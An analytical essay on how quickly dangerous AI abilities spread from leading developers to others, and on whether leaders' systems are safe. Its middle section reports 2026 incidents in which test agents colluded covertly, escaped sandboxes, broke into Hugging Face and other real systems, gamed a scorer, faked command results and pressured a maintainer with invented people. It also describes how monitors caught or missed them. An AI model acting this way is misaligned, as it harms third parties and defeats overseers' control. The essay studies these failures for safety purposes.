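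As a given level of AI performance becomes cheaper, more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better system, so the biggest spenders can build more capable systems too (the performance effect). Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches that level first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest spender is far ahead and may have run into new dangers.

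It makes sense to watch the largest developers most closely, but this doesn't stop older dangers from spreading. If the leading developers find that a model is uncontrollable and refuse to use it, other people will still eventually be able to build a similar one.

The model leaves out several things that affect how quickly others catch up. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, and they publish less than they used to. OpenAI described its methods for GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about those for GPT-4 in 2023. Both changes lengthen the lead. But followers can catch up if performance reaches a point beyond which improvement has little practical use. Some dangerous tools may never need much computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues worry that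 similar tools could help people develop biological weapons, and the first developer to face that danger might be a university laboratory.

### How fast the cost falls

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Anson Ho collects the main ones in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A 2024 paper he co-wrote found that the computing needed for a given result fell about threefold a year, the rate the MIRI treaty's designers also cite. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, leads to an estimate of about sixfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's designers, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

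At a rate of r times a year, a hundredfold fall takes log 100 / log r years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho's 2024 paper | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Ho's current best guess | 2.0 years |
| 16 times | Scher's median | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 years |

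If methods improve threefold a year and a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, the cost of training an equally capable model falls a hundredfold in about 3.2 years. A $100 million training run would then cost $1 million, which a small company could pay. Barnett points out that any legal limit set in FLOP would have to come down as methods improve.

The estimates differ partly because the threefold figure covers only pre-training, the main stage of training. The higher ones include some of the gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model, for example, to reason at length.

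Scher also measures something different, how fast followers catch up. For each level of an index of ten tests, Scher tracked the least computing any model had used to reach it and calculated how fast that minimum fell. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is reachable, and they can train on the leader's outputs without adding the leader's computing to their own total. So a rate of 60 doesn't mean that the leaders' own methods improve 60-fold a year.

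The data are also thin. Scher's estimates for different levels of the index range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. One critic suspected that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed those models, the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the objection and agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up, but still thought Scher's method overestimates the rate, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Scher expects a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

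Small developers may benefit less than any of these averages suggest. Ho describes experiments in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the progress grows with scale like this, the largest developers gain the most from it. But these experiments were tiny compared with real training runs, and Ho thinks better data explains a large part of the progress. His best guess of tenfold a year has an 80% range of 2 to 50.

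The catch-up rate is the relevant one for judging who else will soon have a dangerous ability, because copying is part of how people catch up. A government could reasonably plan for a rate of 10 to 20 times a year, which means a hundredfold fall in 18 months to two years, but it shouldn't be very surprised if the rate turns out to be 3 times a year.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measured the lag directly and found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the most capable open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The open-weight model counted as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of recalculations from resampled test scores. If Epoch had required it to have the higher score outright, the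 lag would have been six months.

Epoch's estimate of four months is probably too short. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch's figure by that factor would give a lag of seven or eight months, though this is a crude adjustment. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so Epoch can't include them. Epoch changed the statistical method behind its index in November 2026, so later figures may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones.

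A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind on another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but by then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Averages over many subjects are also a poor guide to any particular danger. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI then had the models try a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would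 take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025.

A full attempt on the network also cost less with the followers, at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

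AISI's test networks had no defenders fighting back, and its staff made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag on these tests may be slightly shorter. But CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026 AISI had seen some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from comparisons with models older than these two, so it doesn't show that followers will match the jump as quickly.

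Newer figures are at the long end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and at six to seven months in October on hacking. These tests differ from AISI's, so they don't show that the lag is growing. A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

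In the model of Pilz and colleagues, individuals catch up last because they have to wait until they can afford the training, but published weights remove that wait. Someone who could never afford to train GLM-5.3 could download it the day Z.ai released it. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. People do use open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese ones held the top five places in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though many users of closed models buy them elsewhere.

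### How they catch up

The lag is shorter than one would expect from the followers' budgets. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. If those companies relied only on waiting for better methods, closing a tenfold gap would take about two years if methods became 3 times as efficient each year, and one year if they became 10 times as efficient. Total spending is a poor guide to what any one model cost, but followers probably have some help beyond general improvements in methods.

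Some of the followers' progress comes from their own research. DeepSeek has invented notable training methods, and a shortage of chips forces developers to economise. But testing ideas takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI and Google produced many of the largest advances, including the first models that reason at length. Ho sees no reason to expect followers to out-invent the leaders.

Copying an idea is easier than developing it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months from limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

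Staff who change jobs can take the details of efficiency improvements with them. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that this had become the main way these improvements spread, because the leading companies had stopped publishing them. But staff also move to the leading companies, which pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Nobody seems to have measured how much these moves help others catch up.

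Distillation probably helps followers the most, and it works best for narrow abilities. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 1.5 billion weights, the small model scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. Ho guesses that distillation can cut the computing needed for broad ability several-fold, but not tenfold.

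Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Ho writes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion word-pieces this way, when about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. The blogger ignacyr writes in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* that the director of the White House science office also accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, but gave the public no proof. Moonshot replied that the two releases were only 37 days apart, too short a time to train such a model. This is a good argument against K3 having been built entirely from Fable 5's outputs, but Moonshot could still have used them in a last stage of training, or used the outputs of older Claude models throughout.

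Theft would be faster still, because the thief gets the whole model at once. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, argue that a stolen model could also become more useful to the thief. Building on one today takes skilled researchers. If AI learns to improve AI, a handful of people with ordinary technical skills might be enough, and the model could become far more dangerous after the theft. The paper calls rapid self-improvement speculative. But the security it proposes, which could stop the best-resourced attackers, would take years to put in place, so companies can't wait to start until they know whether such self-improvement will happen.

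The measured lags don't distinguish between these routes, and they also depend on which developers choose to publish their weights. Ho reports that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered on open ones. If the best followers stopped publishing their weights, the open-weight lag would grow even if those companies were no further behind.

### If AI does the research

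The lead could also grow, because the leading companies can put more copies of better models to work on their own research than anyone else can. In April 2026, Ho thought the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Five months later, Amodei reported that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Measured lags would reflect such a change slowly. Suppose a follower is four months behind and the leader then doubles its speed. A year later, the follower has reached the level that the leader passed eight months earlier, so researchers would report a lag of eight months. But at its own speed, the follower would need 16 months to reach the level the leader has by then.

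So far there is no clear sign that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the average lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, while AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking shrank. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open-weight models will perpetually be catching up to closed ones, which will keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks.

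How far the leaders could pull away depends on the returns to research. Suppose that doubling all the research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of AI methods by 2ʳ. AI systems that do research can make progress faster and faster if r is above 1, but the acceleration dies out if r is below 1. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1, and Ho thinks they contain two opposing errors. Some start from progress of threefold a year, which he considers too slow, and correcting this raises r. But they also include gains that came from training with more computing power rather than from research, and correcting this lowers r. On balance, he thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he used to, but he doesn't rule it out.

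The number of chips that automated research requires also affects who would benefit from it. If it requires an enormous number, the companies that own those chips get further ahead, and a thief with a stolen model can't keep up. If it requires few, the leader may still get further ahead quickly, but anyone who obtains its model can make the same progress.

A longer lead would not necessarily delay the danger. If the leader reaches a dangerous ability a year sooner and everyone else reaches it when they would have anyway, people get an extra year of warning, but the ability doesn't become common any later. It could become common sooner if the leader's new methods leak.

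### What would settle the question

To narrow the range of estimates for algorithmic progress, researchers would have to train models with old and new methods at a much larger scale than they have so far, and measure the gains from better data and post-training separately. The companies best able to pay for this have commercial reasons to keep the results private. They could at least disclose how much computing each model took.

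One small test is already due. In the discussion of Scher's estimate, the critic predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released a year earlier, with about a thirteenth of its training compute. Scher also thought this quite likely. A much smaller fall in the compute needed would count against both of them.

The most useful measurement of the lead would be the time between a dangerous ability appearing inside a company and appearing in a model anyone can download. Outsiders usually see only the later part of that period because they don't know when the company first had the ability. Mythos Preview is a good case to follow because AISI recorded such a large jump. The date when an open-weight model first matches it on the same tests will show whether a lag of about half a year still holds after a sudden advance by the leaders. Developers could test the effect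 of automated research by recording how much their methods improve while their computing power stays constant.

Models that companies withhold could also help show how much distillation matters, since rivals can't train on outputs they never see. If followers match withheld models as quickly as released ones, distillation doesn't explain how they stay close. If they take much longer, a careful developer can lengthen its lead by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the income from selling that model.

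## Whether the leaders' systems are safe and can protect against others'

A longer lead helps other people only if the leading developer can make its own systems safe and then use them against dangerous systems built elsewhere. In 2026, models from two of the leading companies broke into outside organisations' computers, which nobody had intended. This happened during safety tests, which people expect careful developers to run.

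### Break-ins during safety tests

The models were being tested on how well they could hack. They worked as agents, carrying out the task by themselves over many steps. Agents in such tests normally work inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should keep them from affecting anything outside it.

The largest incident happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it mainly to a research model the company never planned to release. In May, while OpenAI was training this and other new models, agents that should have worked separately began leaving notes for one another in an internal service for installing software. They also found a way through the service to the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They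 rebuilt the service, which wiped the notes, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. The test had 898 such tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, learned from about 1,300 transcripts. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a general way to cheat. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program might reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.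 About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check for cheating, so none of this effort to fool it could have improved their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring didn't raise an alarm until 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. By then the agents had also taken full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them.

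Anthropic then searched its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, they did have access. The three models involved behaved differently:

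- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model's written reasoning noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then took the date 2026 as proof that the setting was staged.
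- An unreleased test model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, but stopped after working out that it was real.

Two of the organisations did not notice the break-ins until Anthropic told them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had deliberately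 allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking, so no agent had escaped from a sandbox. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar cases on the same day.

### How much the incidents count against the careful developers

None of this was loss of control in the narrow sense, since people stopped the agents once they noticed them. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to pass their tests, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although more than 7% of the transcripts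 contained faked command results. The fakes the investigators saw were all simple, easily noticed trials of the method.

An agent can gather power without having a sinister aim. Some of OpenAI's agents, in pursuit of a test score, stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group because these might be useful later. This is roughly what people who worry about loss of control have long predicted, though on a small scale.

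How often this behaviour occurs depends greatly on the setting. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs included break-ins, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one run in five. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary use. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario, and some of AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks so that they appeared impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

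Both companies say that their usual safeguards would have made a large difference. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also calculates that its monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, OpenAI tested the monitor after the event, when it already knew what to look for, and its agreement with the outside investigators excluded any judgement of its safeguards. Still, a hundredfold reduction is large enough that the safeguards probably would have made a large difference.

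This defence is less reassuring if the plan is to use AI to make AI safe. In Carlsmith's safety loop, a company would run many of its newest agents internally on research problems that may have no solution. OpenAI's agents went wrong under very similar conditions. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is much better than eight days, but more than 50 agents were posting on the July message board within a few hours of its first message.

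Better security alone may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers expect similar incidents as agents improve, even if controls get better. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its most recent model was the one that stopped, but admits that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

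In AISI's test, models from both companies went beyond what the testers had allowed, and both companies had run hard hacking tests without their normal safeguards. These similarities are some evidence that developers share flaws, and that their risks are less independent than the example of ten developers mostly assumed.

The incidents can't show that careful developers are less safe than others. Anthropic found its cases only because it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure, and a developer that keeps no transcripts or never reads them will have nothing to report. A company's published incidents therefore reflect its openness as well as its safety.

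Afterwards, OpenAI did pause some of its training, and in September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already written that its Astra-class models might have "cyber-critical capabilities". Giving up a release is the kind of costly limit that defines a careful developer here. It also means that a leading company had built a system it could not yet make safe enough by its own standard. In Carlsmith's terms, its capability frontier had moved beyond its safety range, at least for public use. Withholding the model protects customers, but the danger inside the company remains while its staff keep running it.

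### How attack and defence change with scale

Even if a leading developer makes its systems safe, whether they can protect everyone else depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with defending when both sides have similar means. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that this balance changes with how much the two sides invest, although people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology.

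They write an attacker's expected success as F(A, D), where A is what the attacker invests and D is what the defender invests. To study scaling, they increase both while keeping the ratio of A to D fixed. Their simplest example is a wall along a border. If it covers half the border, attackers go round it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940.

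Software works similarly in their model. A defender's systems contain N flaws that nobody has found yet. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, each unit of effort finds one flaw at random, and defenders close whatever they find. If neither side's effort exceeds N, the number of flaws that attackers can use is

A × (N − D) / N.

The table's first two columns of results apply this formula to 100 flaws. The last column adds an assumption that Garfinkel and Dafoe don't make, that users never install a fifth of the fixes.

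| Attackers' effort | Usable flaws if defenders match it | Usable flaws if defenders double it | Usable flaws if defenders match it but users skip a fifth of the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 | 13 | 20 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| 75 | 19 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When attackers and defenders have each found only a tenth of the flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so nine out of ten of the attackers' discoveries still work. More searching by both sides then mostly helps attackers. Once each side has found half of the flaws, further searching helps defenders, because they have already fixed a growing share of what attackers discover. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term OD-scaling for this pattern, in which growth in both sides' efforts first favours attack and then defence.

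They give four conditions that together produce it. Full protection at any one point must defeat an attack there. Defenders must have enough resources to fully protect every point. Until every point is fully protected, attackers must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must succeed if it gets through at any point and fail otherwise.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about protecting every point. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and a ship fires two at every incoming missile, 0.2² = 4% of the missiles get through. That means four get through out of 100 and 40 out of 1,000, so growth on both sides always favours the attacker. A ship that fired enough interceptors might stop every missile, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure, but think defence against drone swarms might do better because drones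 can hover and coordinate.

Attackers need only one success, but according to the theory, whether they get it depends on whether defenders can cover everything, and this differs from one danger to another.

### Why safe systems might still fail to protect people

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would in many situations fail to stop bad ones. The reasons include an imbalance between attack and defence, people's lack of trust in the good systems, and limited resources.

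The imbalance is clearest where destroying something is much easier than protecting it. An attacker may also need to win in only one field. If a disease spreads that nobody can contain, or a system seizes control of weapons, good defenses in other fields are little help.

Defensive systems also have to be trusted, because they need access to what they protect. A hospital that lets an AI agent repair its network gives the agent most of what an intruder would want, and after the incidents of 2026 it has good reason to hesitate. It would be right to hesitate even if the agent were perfectly safe, as long as it couldn't tell that the agent was safe.

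OpenAI's incident also suggests how a hostile system might subvert a defensive one. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The models' scruples affected what they did, but weren't dependable under pressure from other agents. An agent guarding a power grid would face messages from a hostile system trying to persuade it.

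Defenders also have to respect limits that attackers ignore. Anthropic's newest model was right to stop when it recognised a real target, but a law-abiding AI would also have to stop if that target were a server from which a rogue system was operating. While the defender asked the owner or the police for permission, the rogue system could copy itself to other machines. Relaxing the rules for defensive AI would reduce this disadvantage, but would also let the defender do more damage if it turned out to be unsafe.

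Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The solutions he considers are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, using friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these. His pessimism is strongest for a system that can do irreversible damage soon after it escapes, because defenders then have no time to get permission to act.

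Optimists can reply that defenders start with large advantages. The leading companies have many times the computing power of their followers, and the table shows how much this could help. If defenders put in twice the attackers' effort, they find every flaw by the time attackers have found half. Early access helps in the same way. Suppose defenders are at an effort of 50 when attackers are at 10, and at 90 when attackers reach 50. Attackers then have five usable flaws at both points. If the two sides had reached 50 together, attackers would have had 25.

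Legal power gives defenders advantages as well as restrictions. A government can order a company to disconnect a server, freeze a bank account or recall a product, and it can publicly ask millions of people for help. A rogue AI has to hide from the people it relies on or deceive them. Defenders can also prepare in advance, when there is time to get permission.

In his response to *AI 2027*, Buterin also argues that if the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which AI transforms industry but public health still moves as slowly as it does today. But the argument assumes that the second-strongest AI is loyal and that building owners let it install the equipment.

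All these advantages come from having money, computing power and the law on one's side, and they protect others only if somebody uses them for defence. A company could instead spend its extra computing power on new products.

### Defending software

Cybersecurity should be the strongest case for hoping that leaders can protect everyone. Software flaws are finite, a fix can reach millions of machines, and defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated searching to favour defence in the long run if the tools found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They added that defenders would benefit sooner if different tools tend to find the same flaws, because each flaw a defender fixes is then more likely to be one an attacker would have found.

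Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by releasing Mythos Preview only to them. It could not make the head start long by itself, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a large jump in hacking ability at about the same time. Open-weight models were only about half a year behind, and in August OpenAI warned that many models from other developers, including open ones, would soon be as capable as the models that had attacked Hugging Face.

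Half a year is long enough to search a great deal of important code, but defenders may be held back less by finding flaws than by fixing them. The Claude models got into their three victims' systems with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and needed no undiscovered flaws. Two of the victims had not noticed. The incidents therefore look most like the last column of the table, where there are many holes that somebody already knows how to close. Delays in closing them are more dangerous now that open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can turn fixes into attacks before users receive the fixes.

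Conventional defences still helped. The public code library's security system automatically removed Mythos 5's package, and a human maintainer rejected the malicious code in AISI's case. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It recommends that organisations get basic security right, which they could do without help from a leading AI company.

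On this evidence, careful leaders can probably make the best-maintained systems much harder to attack. Small organisations with neglected computers would benefit less and could become more exposed as attackers get better tools. Overall protection would then be closer to the total-effort good that supporters of adaptation have in mind.

### Defending against disease

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future research, but their conditions suggest where defence might work. There are too many possible pathogens for defenders to prepare a vaccine for each one. They might be able to protect every crowded room, though, because the number of rooms is limited. Clean air also works against many airborne diseases, including new ones. So Buterin's filters and lamps have a better chance of reaching saturation than vaccines do.

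More computing power speeds up this defence only a little, since factories still have to make the equipment and people have to install it. An AI company could design a better filter in a week but have no influence over whether a school buys it. Attackers also have to do physical work, which may protect people for a while, because someone with perfect instructions can still contaminate a sample or fail to keep cells alive.

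A randomised trial reported in 2026 measured how much AI helps with such work. It assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone, and had them attempt laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that the models had helped novices to finish.

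This is reassuring about the models in the trial, which dated from the middle of 2025, but much less so about later ones. The trial was also too small to rule out a considerable effect. With about 76 people in each group, the results are statistically compatible with AI doing anything from lowering the success rate by about 9 percentage points to raising it by about 6. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it roughly seven times out of ten. A result for novices also doesn't settle how much AI could help a trained biologist, who can already do the practical work and may lack only a plan.

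For now, the difficulty of laboratory work may protect people more than any AI defence does. The leading developers' care contributes little to that protection, which would weaken if models became better at helping people solve practical problems or if machines took over the laboratory work.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Judging whether the leaders' systems are safe requires more access than the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also search the training data for earlier cases. In a deeper investigation, they would remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. This could show whether OpenAI is right about the causes. OpenAI suspects, for instance,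 that its agents learned to collaborate without permission partly because it had trained models to work in teams.

Outside testers could also give each new model impossible tasks in a sealed copy of a company's network, with tempting ways out, and publish how often it takes them. To show with 95% confidence that it does so in fewer than one run in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent runs with no cases. Even that would not show how a more capable successor behaves. A model may also act differently if it suspects a test, as Mythos 5 did because it mistook the real internet for a test. The most persuasive evidence would be a long record of heavy use inside the companies, under monitoring that outsiders can inspect, in which misbehaviour becomes rarer as the models become more capable.

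For software, researchers can estimate how close defenders are to finding every flaw. If two AI systems search the same code independently, and one finds 60 flaws and the other 50, with 30 in common, the total is probably about 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The true number is higher if the systems tend to notice the same kinds of flaw. Companies could repeat this after each round of fixes to see whether the total is falling or whether new code is adding flaws as fast as old ones are fixed. They would also have to report how long users take to install the fixes, and compare this with how long an open-weight model takes to turn a fix into an attack.

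A contest on a closed network could test the rest of the argument. One group of AI agents would attack and another would defend, and the defenders would have to obey the law and wait for human permission. The organisers could vary each side's computing power and head start to measure how large an advantage the defenders need to make up for these limits.

A repeat of the novice biology trial would need to use current models. It would also need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A separate trial should recruit people with laboratory training. To test defenses, a city could measure how long it takes to get clean-air equipment working in most of its schools, hospitals and offices, and how much less illness spreads there afterwards.

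## What happens when only some developers hold back

When one developer holds back, its rivals may copy its caution or rush ahead. Researchers were modelling races between AI developers years before any AI company paused, and their models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

### Two models of a race

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e = 1, a team is indifferent between a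 rival's safe victory and a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team gains by changing its precautions alone. With n teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know (and s never exceeds 1):

- If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, each sets s = μ / (ne).
- If each team knows only its own ability, it sets s = c / (1 + (n − 1)e).
- If every team knows every ability, the most able team sets s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the next.

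If teams know one another's capabilities, a leader that took more precautions than Δ / e, its capability lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, would give the second team a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each of n teams expects to win one race in n, and its precautions matter only if it wins. Cutting them slightly raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, so each extra team makes caution less worthwhile.

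The table applies the formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2, so the largest possible gap in ability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Risk if they know no abilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

The number of teams affects the risk most in this model. Knowing more about abilities also makes the race more dangerous, mainly when there are only two teams. Less enmity greatly reduces the risk. If enmity (e) is 0.5, five teams that know nothing about anyone's ability run a 20% risk instead of 60%. If teams hardly mind losing and each knows only its own ability, extra teams can even reduce the danger, because the most able team in a large group probably has some ability to spare.

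The finding about knowledge challenges the case for more openness among AI companies, but only for openness about their abilities. Many proposals for openness are meant to let companies check one another's precautions and agree to match them, which teams in the model cannot do.

In Polborn's 2025 model, the most reckless player determines the outcome for everyone, and adding players reduces recklessness. An invented contest shows how this can happen. Each player's chance of winning is proportional to the risk it takes, the total risk equals the highest risk that any player takes, and each player would lose as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning. Two players who take equal risks have no incentive to go above 14%. With five players, that limit falls to 12%, and with ten, to 8%.

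The invented contest differs from the older model mainly in whether a loser's recklessness causes harm. Armstrong and his co-authors assume it doesn't, since only the winner's AI matters, so a team with many rivals will probably never be harmed by its own shortcuts. In the contest, a player that goes further than the rest endangers itself whether or not it wins, while its expected share of the prize shrinks as more players join.

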